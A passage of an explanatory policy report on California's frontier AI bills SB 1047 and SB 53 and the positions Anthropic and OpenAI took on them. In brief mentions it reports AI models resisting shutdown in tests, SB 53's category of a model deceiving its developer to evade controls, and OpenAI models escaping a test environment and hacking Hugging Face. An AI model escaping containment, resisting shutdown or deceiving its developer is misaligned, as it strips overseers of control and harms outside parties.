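# Frontier AI companies' positions on California SB 1047 and SB 53

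## The two California bills and how companies take positions on them

The California Legislature passed two bills on the catastrophic risks of the most powerful AI models, the first in August 2024 and the second in September 2025. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). He signed the second, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), exactly a year later. Few companies build models large enough for either bill to affect them, and five of those companies took different positions on the bills.

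- Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave SB 1047 conditional support and endorsed SB 53.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53. In August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter.
- Google, which makes the Gemini models, opposed SB 1047. Trade associations did most of the industry's formal arguing over SB 53.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, also opposed SB 1047. It had a particular stake as a publisher of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.
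- xAI makes the chatbot Grok. Its founder, Elon Musk, endorsed SB 1047 personally, which is a different act from a company endorsing it.

The two bills differ so much in substance that a company could oppose one and accept the other without changing its views. Judging the companies' positions therefore starts with reading both bills.

### SB 1047 as the Legislature passed it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that trained someone else's covered model further ("fine-tuned" it) became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation. The dollar thresholds would have changed only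 with inflation.

The figure 10^26 is a total number of operations. A staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), mistakenly gives it as operations "per second". SB 1047's definition of a "computing cluster" required a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster at that minimum would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

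Before training a model, a developer had to put protections in place against theft and misuse, build the capability for a "full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company was following it. It also had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol, and show the Attorney General the full version on request. Full shutdown meant halting training and every copy of the model the developer controlled. It did not include copies of an open-weight model already on other people's machines, but the protocol still had to cover the risk that others would modify the model.

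Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill counted four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does what would be a serious crime if a person did it;
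- other harms of comparable gravity.

The bill then required the developer to take reasonable care to install safeguards, and it forbade release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. "Reasonable care" is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and SB 1047 left it open-ended. A court would have considered the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive, so a company could have followed its own protocol exactly and still lost in court.

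SB 1047 also required outside oversight. From January 2026, each developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. A chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Theft of the model's parameters or a model acting on its own initiative would have counted as an incident even if no one was harmed, provided the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations and guidance. The board would have included one seat for the AI industry and one for the open-source community, but no member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

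Only the Attorney General could have sued developers for breaking these safety rules. The main fines were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model that took $100 million of computing to train, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million. These fines would have applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction over any violation, even before any harm had happened, and this pre-harm enforcement became one of the main things the companies argued about.

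This was the bill even after amendments in August 2024 softened it. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the amendments removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury. The Assembly then passed the bill 48–16 and the Senate 30–9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

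### The veto and the Working Group

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted any framework to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do.

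Newsom's message did not reconcile those objections. The objection that small models may be as dangerous as large ones is a reason to regulate more models, while the objection that the rules burden harmless uses is a reason to regulate fewer. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Opponents of state regulation might have hoped he would take the opposite position on both points.

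On the same day, he announced that his administration had enlisted leaders in the field to help, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group released a draft report in March 2025, took public comments, and issued the final version on 17 June 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025).

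The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), endorsed no particular bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it advised the state to gather evidence that companies hold and governments lack. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes its comparison with the tobacco industry, whose internal research on smoking the public did not see. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from that case that policymakers need access to AI companies' own risk assessments. They recommended public information on risks and safeguards, and a system for reporting adverse events that would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. They also recommended whistleblower protection that covers more than illegal conduct, because a company can break its own safety policy without breaking any law.

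They were cautious about scope. They thought no single threshold would suit every purpose, and they asked for a way to change the metrics as well as the threshold values. They also called thresholds based on developer size "generally undesirable", citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model.

### SB 53 as signed

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, it only declared an intent to legislate on frontier AI. His amendments of 27 February added whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. The Senate passed the bill 37–0 in May, but that vote is poor evidence of support for regulating frontier models, because Wiener added the transparency rules only in July, after the Working Group had reported. In a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency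 Measure*, he presented these rules as a way to turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the votes on the finished bill as 59–7 in the Assembly and 29–8 in the Senate.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It replaces SB 1047's cost test with a revenue test. The heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

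A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including the thresholds at which it treats a capability as dangerous, its use of outside evaluators, and its security for unreleased models. The law doesn't set a required level of safety for any of the ten. It adds a penalty for breaking the framework, which the earlier voluntary documents lacked. A company may still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

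The developer must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

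A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially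 raises catastrophic risk. A near miss would often have been reportable under SB 1047 but usually is not under SB 53.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their superiors. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The rules do not protect contractors.

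The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Latham & Watkins' client alert *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes the fine as applying to frontier developers in general, but the statute limits it to large ones. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the act but don't face this fine. Older drafts of SB 53 also cause confusion, because one included a $10 million maximum that never became law, and Wiener's July version sent incident reports to the Attorney General.

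SB 53 does not let the state block a model's release and, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, creates no "new liability for harms caused by AI systems". The state can fine a company for failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement or breaking its own framework, even if no one has been injured.

Newsom's veto message objected that SB 1047 regulated only the largest models and disregarded the setting in which people use them. SB 53, which he signed, does the same. Its revenue test narrows the main duties further, against the Working Group's advice on developer size. The Legislature addressed the worry about smaller models only with a finding that they may one day need "additional legislation". Newsom's stated objection on scope therefore cannot explain why he rejected one bill and accepted the other. SB 53's lighter duties and the backing of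 a panel he had convened probably explain the difference. SB 53 is also weaker on the "verify" half of the motto than on the "trust" half. An earlier draft required independent audits from 2030, but the final text does not.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training compute, plus large fine-tunes | Over 10^26 operations, including later training |
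| Companies | Any developer of a covered model; some duties for operators of computing clusters | All frontier developers; heavier duties above $500 million in group revenue |
| Before training | Cybersecurity, shutdown capability, safety protocol | No separate duties |
| Standard of conduct | Reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | Compliance with the company's own published framework |
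| Published documents | Redacted protocol and audit report | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; the framework describes any use of third parties |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, to the Attorney General | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger |
| Internal use | Same assessment as for release | Confidential summaries to the state |
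| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety incident risk |
| Changes to thresholds | State agency by regulation, with the Board's approval | Department of Technology recommends, Legislature decides |
| Maximum fine on developers | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent, for harm or imminent threat | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
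| Court orders to stop a developer | Yes, for any violation | None at the state's request |

### How a company takes a position

A company that wants to change a bill writes to its author or to the committees that hear it. Before each hearing, committee staff prepare an analysis that quotes some of the letters and lists who supports or opposes the bill. The analysis for the Assembly hearing of 11 September 2025 quotes a long letter from Anthropic in favour of SB 53 and a joint letter from three business associations asking for changes. Such letters are the best evidence of what a company wanted because they name provisions, so a reader can compare the requests with the final text.

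The lists use formal labels such as "support" and "oppose". "Support if amended" means the writer will back the bill once the Legislature makes certain changes, and "oppose unless amended" means the writer will drop its opposition on the same terms. These conditional labels leave room for bargaining, but they don't show how large the requested changes are. A request to fix a definition and a request to remove the bill's main enforcement power both fit under "oppose unless amended". The labels also go out of date. In September 2025, staff warned that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions after amendments published late the previous week.

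Once both houses have passed a bill, companies address their letters to the governor, who can sign or veto it but cannot amend it. A company writing at this stage can no longer bargain for changes and must support the bill, oppose it, or take a careful position in between.

Trade associations let companies oppose a bill without signing anything themselves. On SB 53, the register lists the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and three other associations as opposed. It lists the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Insights Association as "oppose unless amended". Anthropic is the only one of the five AI companies listed, and it is listed in support. An association's letter is evidence of a member's position, but weaker evidence than the member's own letter, because members may disagree and the public sees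 only the joint text. A company that pays for an association's lobbying and never distances itself from the result still bears some responsibility for it.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI are all missing from that register, and their absence is harder to interpret than a stated position. It could reflect indifference, a wish to avoid a public fight, or confidence that an association would represent them. The register also includes only positions that reached one committee by one date. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls SB 53 a law that OpenAI opposed, but the register doesn't show that opposition.

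Companies also take positions on a bill after the governor has signed it. Praise then commits a company to little, because the text is already fixed. A request to amend a law in force commits it to more, at least if the request names the changes, because legislators can act on it. OpenAI made such a request in August 2026, a month after its own models had broken into another company's systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

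### Timeline

- **7 February 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **August 2024:** Amendments remove the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause.
- **28 August 2024:** The Assembly passes SB 1047, 48–16.
- **29 August 2024:** The Senate gives final approval, 30–9.
- **29 September 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and announces the expert group.
- **7 January 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53.
- **March 2025:** The Working Group publishes its draft report.
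- **28 May 2025:** The Senate passes the early version of SB 53, 37–0.
- **17 June 2025:** The Working Group publishes its final report.
- **1 July 2025:** The US Senate votes 99–1 to drop a provision that would have barred states from regulating AI.
- **9 July 2025:** Wiener announces the transparency rules in SB 53.
- **5 September 2025:** The Assembly makes the last amendments to SB 53.
- **8 September 2025:** Anthropic endorses SB 53.
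- **12 September 2025:** The Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7.
- **13 September 2025:** The Senate agrees to the Assembly's amendments, 29–8.
- **29 September 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI models escape a test environment and hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.
- **22 August 2026:** Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reports OpenAI's request that the state amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards".

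## Anthropic: conditional support for SB 1047, endorsement of SB 53

About three weeks before SB 1047 came up in its last committee before the Assembly floor, Anthropic (2024) sent the committee's chair, Buffy Wicks, a seven-page letter dated 23 July. The letter was labeled "support if amended", but Anthropic wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood. It asked for fifteen changes and promised support if the Legislature made all of them. If legislators made only some, the company "may or may not" support the result.

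### The July letter

Anthropic accepted the bill's premise. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm soon, either through misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons or by acting destructively on their own. It did not believe companies had adequate incentives to manage those risks without regulation. It also thought companies could afford to meet the bill's basic duty. It had applied its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to two product launches and found the burden reasonable for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model.

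Anthropic's main objection was to the state judging safety plans before anything had gone wrong. It argued that AI safety had no established best practices. Its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had spent months writing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the policy's first use on a product exposed many ambiguities. The version of SB 1047 then before the Assembly required tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. It also required developers to consider guidance that a new agency, the Frontier Model Division, had yet to write. If a company fell short, the state could sue for large penalties even if no one had been harmed. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that officials with no experience building frontier models would choose the wrong precautions, and that companies would then spend their effort on compliance that did not prevent harm.

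Anthropic argued that if nobody yet knows what a good plan contains, the state should let companies decide the contents and learn by revising them. The state should still require every developer of a model costing more than $100 million to write and publish a plan, and should punish false statements about it. In its summary, Anthropic limited enforcement before harm to publication and honesty, but in its detailed list it also let the state act when a company failed to "implement" its plan or when a catastrophe was imminent. The detailed list is the better guide to what Anthropic wanted because it specifies the changes to the bill.

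A company could meet all those duties by honestly publishing a weak plan. To address this, Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the harm, even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic called this the core of its proposal. It argued that courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack that a terrorist planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. The published plan would record what the developer had believed reasonable. Anthropic expected the design to appeal to sceptics too, since a company that thought the risks imaginary could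 skip the precautions and answer for it in court if it was wrong.

In most of its other requests, Anthropic sought to cut provisions it considered remote from catastrophic risk or needlessly rigid. It said the bill's identity checks on large cloud customers duplicated federal rules. It feared that broad whistleblower protection would let employees leak trade secrets over concerns barely related to catastrophe, and that the rules for contractors would cover everyone from data labellers to food vendors. It also argued from its own experience that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would distract the people dealing with them.

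### What the August amendments gave Anthropic

The committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener said took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Calvin listed the amendments in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The table compares all fifteen requests with the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* as the Legislature passed it two weeks later.

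| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only the duties to write, publish and follow a plan and to be honest about it, and act on imminent catastrophic risk | Main fines only for harm or imminent threat; injunctions for any violation | Partly adopted |
| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the plan in judging "reasonable care" | First of four listed factors; the duty of care also applies before harm | Adopted |
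| Abolish the Frontier Model Division; let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds | Division gone; the agency updates compute thresholds, issues guidance and sets binding rules for audits | Partly adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing for computing and AI models | No pricing rule | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Checks remain, with records kept for seven years | Refused |
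| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the plan | Also protects reports of unreasonable risk from any AI model, even if the employer has broken no law | Refused |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors stay in, but can rely on the developer's internal reporting channel | Partly adopted |
| Allow 15 days for incident reports instead of 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |
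| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Signed statement of compliance, no perjury clause | Adopted |
| Relax the demand for precise, reproducible tests set out before training | Developer records specific tests before release, still in enough detail for others to replicate | Partly adopted |
| Remove wording that might forbid outside testing of an untested model | Exempts use for training or reasonable evaluation | Adopted |
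| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and drop the catch-all category | No such exclusion; catch-all remains | Refused |
| Publish a redacted plan and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the state | Redacted plan is public, but also goes to the Attorney General, who can demand the full text | Partly adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Partly adopted |
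| Replace deletion of a model as a court remedy with secure storage of a few copies | Names neither deletion nor secure storage | Partly adopted |

The Legislature adopted four of Anthropic's requests, partly adopted seven and refused four. The factor on the quality of the plan follows Anthropic's wording closely, so it almost certainly came from Anthropic. Anthropic shares the credit for other changes. Calvin pointed to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers. Wiener said in a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* that he had addressed the core concerns of "Anthropic and many others in the industry".

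One of the larger changes replaced "reasonable assurance", the standard Anthropic had criticised, with "reasonable care", the ordinary negligence standard. The old wording required a plan to give assurance that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. Calvin said the change was meant to allow for harms that no one could have foreseen.

On fines, the Legislature was more lenient toward companies than Anthropic had asked it to be. Anthropic would have let the state act against a company that published no plan, or lied about one, even without any sign of harm. The final text exempted companies from the main fine in such cases.

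The Legislature conceded less on injunctions, which remained available for any violation. Calvin defended this by arguing that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The state could still sue for an injunction before a catastrophe, or seek a fine for an imminent threat, so Silicon Republic overstated the change when it reported that the state could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

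The fine-tuning threshold shows how far a partial concession could fall short of Anthropic's request. For a base model that cost $100 million, Anthropic's formula and the bill both set the threshold at $10 million. For a base model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's formula would have set it at $100 million, so a company could have spent ten times as much on fine-tuning as the bill allowed before taking on a developer's duties.

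Some of the August amendments loosened the bill, but others made its outside audits stricter. Anthropic had not asked the Legislature to drop these audits. The Frontier Model Division would have issued nonbinding guidance for auditors, whereas under the amended bill the Government Operations Agency would write binding rules.

### The letter to Newsom

On 21 August, a week before the Assembly vote, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed (Anthropic, 2024), which fits the count above. Anthropic believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain.

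Anthropic first argued that the bill would make companies more honest about safety. It said that some companies still had no safety plan, others were vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results. Anthropic saw very little downside in a law that fixed this. It also liked that the bill tied a developer's liability to the quality of its plan, and it expected the bill to push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more capable models. It thought companies like itself could feasibly comply, and it was much less worried than before that the bill would hinder innovation.

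Anthropic's main remaining worry was that audits could make the Government Operations Agency's guidance on safety plans compulsory in practice. The guidance itself would not bind developers, but the agency's rules for auditors would bind the auditors, who had to check compliance with the whole bill, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care. Anthropic's best understanding was that the audits would not have this effect, though it found the wording ambiguous. It also saw room for overreach in the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm, and it repeated its objections to the cloud customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the whistleblower rules. It thought all these burdens manageable if the state showed restraint.

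The August letter assessed the bill favourably but did not formally support it. The July letter's heading had stated a position, while the August letter's gave only the bill's number and Wiener's name. Amodei gave Newsom pros and cons to inform his decision but never asked him to sign the bill. He also advised the governor on how to implement the bill if it became law, and how to think about regulation "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". Anthropic broke no promise by withholding formal support, since the Legislature had made only some of the changes it requested.

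Some accounts overstated Anthropic's support for SB 1047. ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models* said that Anthropic supported the bill. In the retrospective *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a supporter of the bill wrote that the company "dithered" over an earlier version and then came out in support.

### The charge that Anthropic weakened the bill

Some of the bill's sympathisers thought Wiener had conceded too much to win Anthropic's approval. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog listed looser legal liability among the changes that Anthropic recommended and Wiener accepted. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’ California's* reported that some industry experts believed amendments made at the direction of technology companies had undermined the bill.

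A writer on the forum LessWrong made a more detailed case in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, which goes through the July letter request by request. The version of the bill Anthropic was responding to let the Attorney General sue a company over a grossly inadequate testing plan. Anthropic wanted this power removed, but the writer considered it the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe. Courts would then probably have to judge a plan's quality after a catastrophe, and the writer doubted that judges with no expertise in AI would do better than the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic also asked for looser rules on reproducible tests, and the writer replied that a company that cannot describe its testing procedure precisely probably cannot carry it out reliably.

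The LessWrong writer who criticized Anthropic's version of SB 1047 was unsure whether the bill would do more good than harm, wanted its pricing rule removed, and agreed with Anthropic that the rules for contractors cost a lot for little obvious benefit. But the writer argued that Anthropic's version would have much less effect, good or bad, and seemed odd coming from a company worried about irreversible disasters.

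A commenter on the same post argued that liability fails as an incentive to prevent the worst disasters, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it good reason to take care. But it would lose no more from causing $400 billion of damage than from causing $5 billion. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance. In his letter to Newsom, Amodei also listed insurance regulation as a way to strengthen companies' incentives, though Anthropic had not proposed it for SB 1047.

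Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse might be as little as one to three years away. He also thought that prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might start to make sense in as little as two to three years. On those estimates, serious misuse could begin before such rules existed, and a state that had not already built an agency would need even longer to enforce them.

Anthropic's defenders can answer that a stronger bill would have been useless if it could not pass. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass, and Wiener called the amendments he had accepted "very reasonable". Anthropic thought the bill attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

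The votes are inconclusive on this point. The Senate passed an earlier version 32–1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) and the softened one 30–9. Opposition had grown in between, so the amendments may have prevented a worse result. They did not win over the bill's prominent critics. On the day Wiener announced the changes, eight members of Congress from California urged Newsom to veto the bill. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called the amendments "more about optics than substance", saying they appeased a couple of leading AI companies and did little for universities and open-source developers.

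Critics also charge that Anthropic helped the bill's opponents. For four weeks that summer, Anthropic was on record as not supporting the bill, and opponents could cite this as the position of a company known for its concern about catastrophic risk. But there is little sign that its letters led to the veto. Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the most expensive models, a focus Anthropic had approved of. His objection to the bill's stringent standards was closer to Anthropic's view in July than to its view in August, when it told him that the burden was feasible. The better-founded criticism is that Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill even though it had concluded that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

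### The endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025 and urged California to pass it (Anthropic, 2025). KQED (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill.

Anthropic gave both safety and competitive reasons for supporting SB 53. The bill would require by law what Anthropic and several rivals already did voluntarily. Without such a requirement for all of them, Anthropic argued, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to keep up with one another. Amodei told KQED that Anthropic had tested its models, and found troubling behaviour such as resistance to being shut down, while remaining profitable and growing fast, so other large companies could do the same. He also welcomed the bill's lighter treatment of small companies, saying that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or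 even just be accused" of it. Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but was not willing to wait for one.

The endorsement came three days after the last amendments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists what the bill had lost since the committee first passed it:

- independent audits;
- whistleblower protection for contractors;
- the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered;
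- public disclosure of risk assessments for models that companies use internally;
- nine-tenths of the maximum penalty.

The revenue threshold for the heavier duties had also risen from $100 million to $500 million. Committee staff said the bill was narrowed in response to opponents' concerns, and they listed Anthropic only as a supporter. Still, Anthropic endorsed the narrowed bill, and its endorsement is not evidence that it would have backed the stronger text of July 2025. The endorsement came early enough to matter, because both houses still had to vote on the amended bill.

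Anthropic named three areas for later improvement but did not make its support conditional on them. It called the threshold of 10^26 operations an acceptable start but warned that relying on training compute might leave out some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and regulators to have the power to update the rules as the technology changed.

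The last of these is a real change in position. In July 2024 Anthropic warned that an agency with wide discretion might damage the whole industry, and it was willing to let thresholds be raised but not lowered, which could only narrow the bill's reach. By September 2025 it was asking for regulators to have more authority than SB 53 gave them, days after legislators had removed the Attorney General's rule-making power from the bill. The change is consistent with what Amodei told Newsom in 2024, that firmer rules might suit a more mature industry. The wish for more detail about tests is easier to reconcile with the earlier letters. Anthropic's complaint in 2024 was largely about having to specify tests before training began, and a company can describe tests it has already run without that difficulty.

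Anthropic said it treated the two bills differently because SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Amodei told KQED that he had thought the central idea of SB 1047 was good but had feared that its "precise tests" would be too rigid and would soon go out of date. He described the company's view of that bill as "mixed feelings".

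The explanation fits the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic read in July 2024 better than the one Newsom vetoed. The final bill required each developer to choose its own tests, and in August 2024 Anthropic praised it for requiring flexible plans whose details were up to the companies. The LessWrong writer pointed out that even the earlier version regulated the structure of a company's evaluations and left the specifics open. SB 1047 did keep mandatory audits and a duty of care that a court could enforce before harm occurred, and a company could reasonably object to both. But Anthropic had weighed those provisions in 2024 and still thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener told KQED that there was never any doubt where Anthropic would come down on safety, although the company's support for SB 1047 the previous summer had been conditional.

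### SB 53 against the requests of 2024

SB 53 met, in whole or in part, all four of Anthropic's requests that the Legislature had refused in 2024. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Cloud companies have no duty to check their customers. The definition of catastrophic risk has no catch-all category, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which covers Anthropic's request on military and intelligence operations. The whistleblower rules leave out contractors, as Anthropic wanted. However, they cover reports of serious danger to the public as well as reports of breaches of the act, which is broader than Anthropic had proposed.

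SB 53's enforcement powers are also close to Anthropic's design. Companies can be fined for lacking a framework, violating it or making misleading statements about it. These violations correspond to the first two grounds for action before harm on Anthropic's detailed list of July 2024. No new agency judges whether the framework is good enough. The record-keeping rule also matches Anthropic's design, requiring a company that redacts its published documents to keep the full text for five years.

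None of this proves that Anthropic wrote the terms. Wiener was drafting for a governor who had vetoed SB 1047, and other companies and their trade associations were also pressing for a narrow bill. SB 53's 24-hour deadline for reporting life-threatening incidents is also stricter than what Anthropic had requested. Wiener did have alternatives, though. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill then awaiting its governor's decision, kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

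SB 53 lacks the part that Anthropic had called the core. It does not direct courts to weigh the quality of a company's framework after a catastrophe, and it does not make a developer share liability when someone else misuses its model. Victims can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but without the clarification that Anthropic had wanted the Legislature to provide.

Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that, with transparency alone, companies could declare "very weak safety and security practices" and risk only public disapproval. He thought it important to add stronger incentives, and suggested liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, or insurance. SB 53 includes none of these. Companies can be fined under the law for breaking their frameworks, but not for writing weak ones. The maximum fine is $1 million, while the law's definition of catastrophic risk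 starts at $1 billion in property damage.

Anthropic did not explain the omission of liability when it endorsed SB 53. Neither its announcement nor its support letter, as quoted by the Assembly committee, mentions liability. Amodei told KQED that the bill could go further, but in the published interview he does not call for adding liability. The most likely reason for the omission is political. After the veto, a bill that created new liability might have failed too, and Anthropic may have preferred two-thirds of its proposal to nothing. That would explain why it endorsed a bill without liability, but not why it left liability off its list of things to add later.

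## OpenAI: from opposing state rules to asking California for stricter ones

OpenAI came out against SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly vote and the same day Anthropic told Newsom that the bill would probably do more good than harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the company's opposition in a letter to Senator Wiener, copied to Newsom and every member of the Assembly (OpenAI, 2024). The letter's heading gave the company's position as "oppose", without the qualifier "unless amended".

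### The letter against SB 1047

Kwon argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. Under SB 1047, companies would have written safety protocols to prevent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and the state would have enforced them. Kwon considered such attacks a national security issue and said the relevant expertise was in the National Security Council, the defence and intelligence agencies, and the Commerce Department, home of the new US AI Safety Institute. Few people have that expertise, and a California regulator would have had to recruit from the same small group. Kwon expected this to spread the experts too thinly and to fragment policy.

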